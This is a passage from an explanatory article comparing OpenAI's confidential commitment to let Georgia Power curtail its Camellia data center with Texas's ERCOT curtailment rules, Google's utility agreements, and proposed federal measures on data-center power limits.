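The law bars customers from this program if they already reduce their use when wholesale prices rise. Prices usually rise before an emergency, so those customers would probably have cut their demand anyway. Excluding them solves part of the baseline problem, because ERCOT doesn't pay for reductions it would have received for free.

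If the emergency gets worse and ERCOT has used nearly all the services available on the market, it may direct the local utility to make large customers with backup generators either run them or cut their load. The rule applies to sites whose generators can serve at least half of their demand and can't export power to the grid. A campus of Camellia's size would need at least 1,600 MW of generators to meet that threshold. OpenAI reportedly plans to use batteries for backup, and it isn't clear that they would count as generation under this rule.

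The last stage is a rolling blackout. Utilities must have a way to curtail customers that connected to high-voltage lines after 2025, with exceptions for certain critical sites. They must install any equipment they need for this before the customer connects. Where feasible, the utility consults the customer to coordinate the reduction, but the law doesn't require the customer's consent.

| | Camellia | Texas: paid cuts | Texas: backup generators | Texas: blackouts |
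|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 1,000 MW | The amount ERCOT buys | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |
| Trigger | High demand or grid strain, with no public threshold | An expected emergency | An emergency in which ERCOT has used nearly all market services | Utilities are disconnecting customers |
| Notice | Not public | At least 24 hours | "Reasonable notice" | Left to each utility's protocol |
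| Hours | Not public | Until the alert ends or load can safely return | No limit in the law | No limit in the law |
| Penalty | Not public | None specified in the law | None specified in the law | None specified in the law |
| Disclosure | Secret contract | Public rules | Public rules | Public rules |

The compulsory cut in Texas is easier to enforce than OpenAI's pledge, but it applies when utilities are already disconnecting customers, so households may lose power at the same time as the data centers. OpenAI has promised to let Georgia Power cut its demand before that point. Georgia Power's right also seems to cover ordinary periods of high demand, so it may be more useful for avoiding new power plants.

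Texas also separates the decision to call a cut from the sale of electricity. ERCOT doesn't earn money from a data center's power bill, whereas Georgia Power would be calling for a cut from one of its most valuable customers. Georgia Power may still be willing to do so, because losing public trust after a blackout would hurt it far more than losing a few hours of sales. But if it were lenient with OpenAI, Georgia has no independent grid operator that could intervene.

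Google's agreements are closer to OpenAI's commitment than the Texas law is, because they are also contracts between a technology company and its utilities. But the public filings on Google's agreement with Indiana Michigan Power leave out the main terms, so readers can't use them to tell whether OpenAI accepted tougher or easier terms.

Georgia could make its terms public without copying Texas. NRDC and its allies asked the PSC to create a separate tariff for large customers, with standard protections, instead of relying on individual contracts and Georgia Power's discretion. They were mainly concerned with payments and collateral, but a tariff is a public document, and the commission could add a standard trigger, notice period and measurement method for customers that offer to cut their demand.

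### The federal proposals

The Senate's permitting bill, which would let states require data centers to accept limits on power use, had not become law when Geman described it on 2 November 2026. Texas has shown that a state can impose such limits without the bill, but its grid is largely separate from other states' grids and mostly outside federal regulation. Explicit federal permission could therefore matter more in Georgia, where a data center might otherwise argue that a state limit interfered with federal authority over the interstate grid.

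Passing the bill wouldn't change Camellia's contract. Georgia would first have to adopt its own requirement, and the wording would determine whether it covered Camellia. In Texas, the compulsory cut applies according to when a customer connects. A similar Georgia rule could cover Camellia if it took effect before 2028, but a rule limited to newly signed contracts would not. OpenAI might also object that the state was rewriting an agreement it had already approved. The August joint statement provides for talks if the law changes, but only about the promises Georgia Power and the PSC staff made to each other.

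The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's order to grid operators on connecting large customers is unlikely to bind the Camellia contract. Georgia Power isn't part of a regional market with an independent grid operator, and its sale of electricity to OpenAI is a retail sale, which the state regulates.

A proposal from the US Department of Energy offers an incentive instead. Customers above 20 MW that agreed to let their demand be cut would get a grid connection study within 60 days, according to the Compute Law Blog. That could persuade other data centers to offer cuts, but Camellia already has its power contract and would gain little from a faster study. The proposal also wouldn't give federal officials a way to enforce OpenAI's commitment in Georgia.
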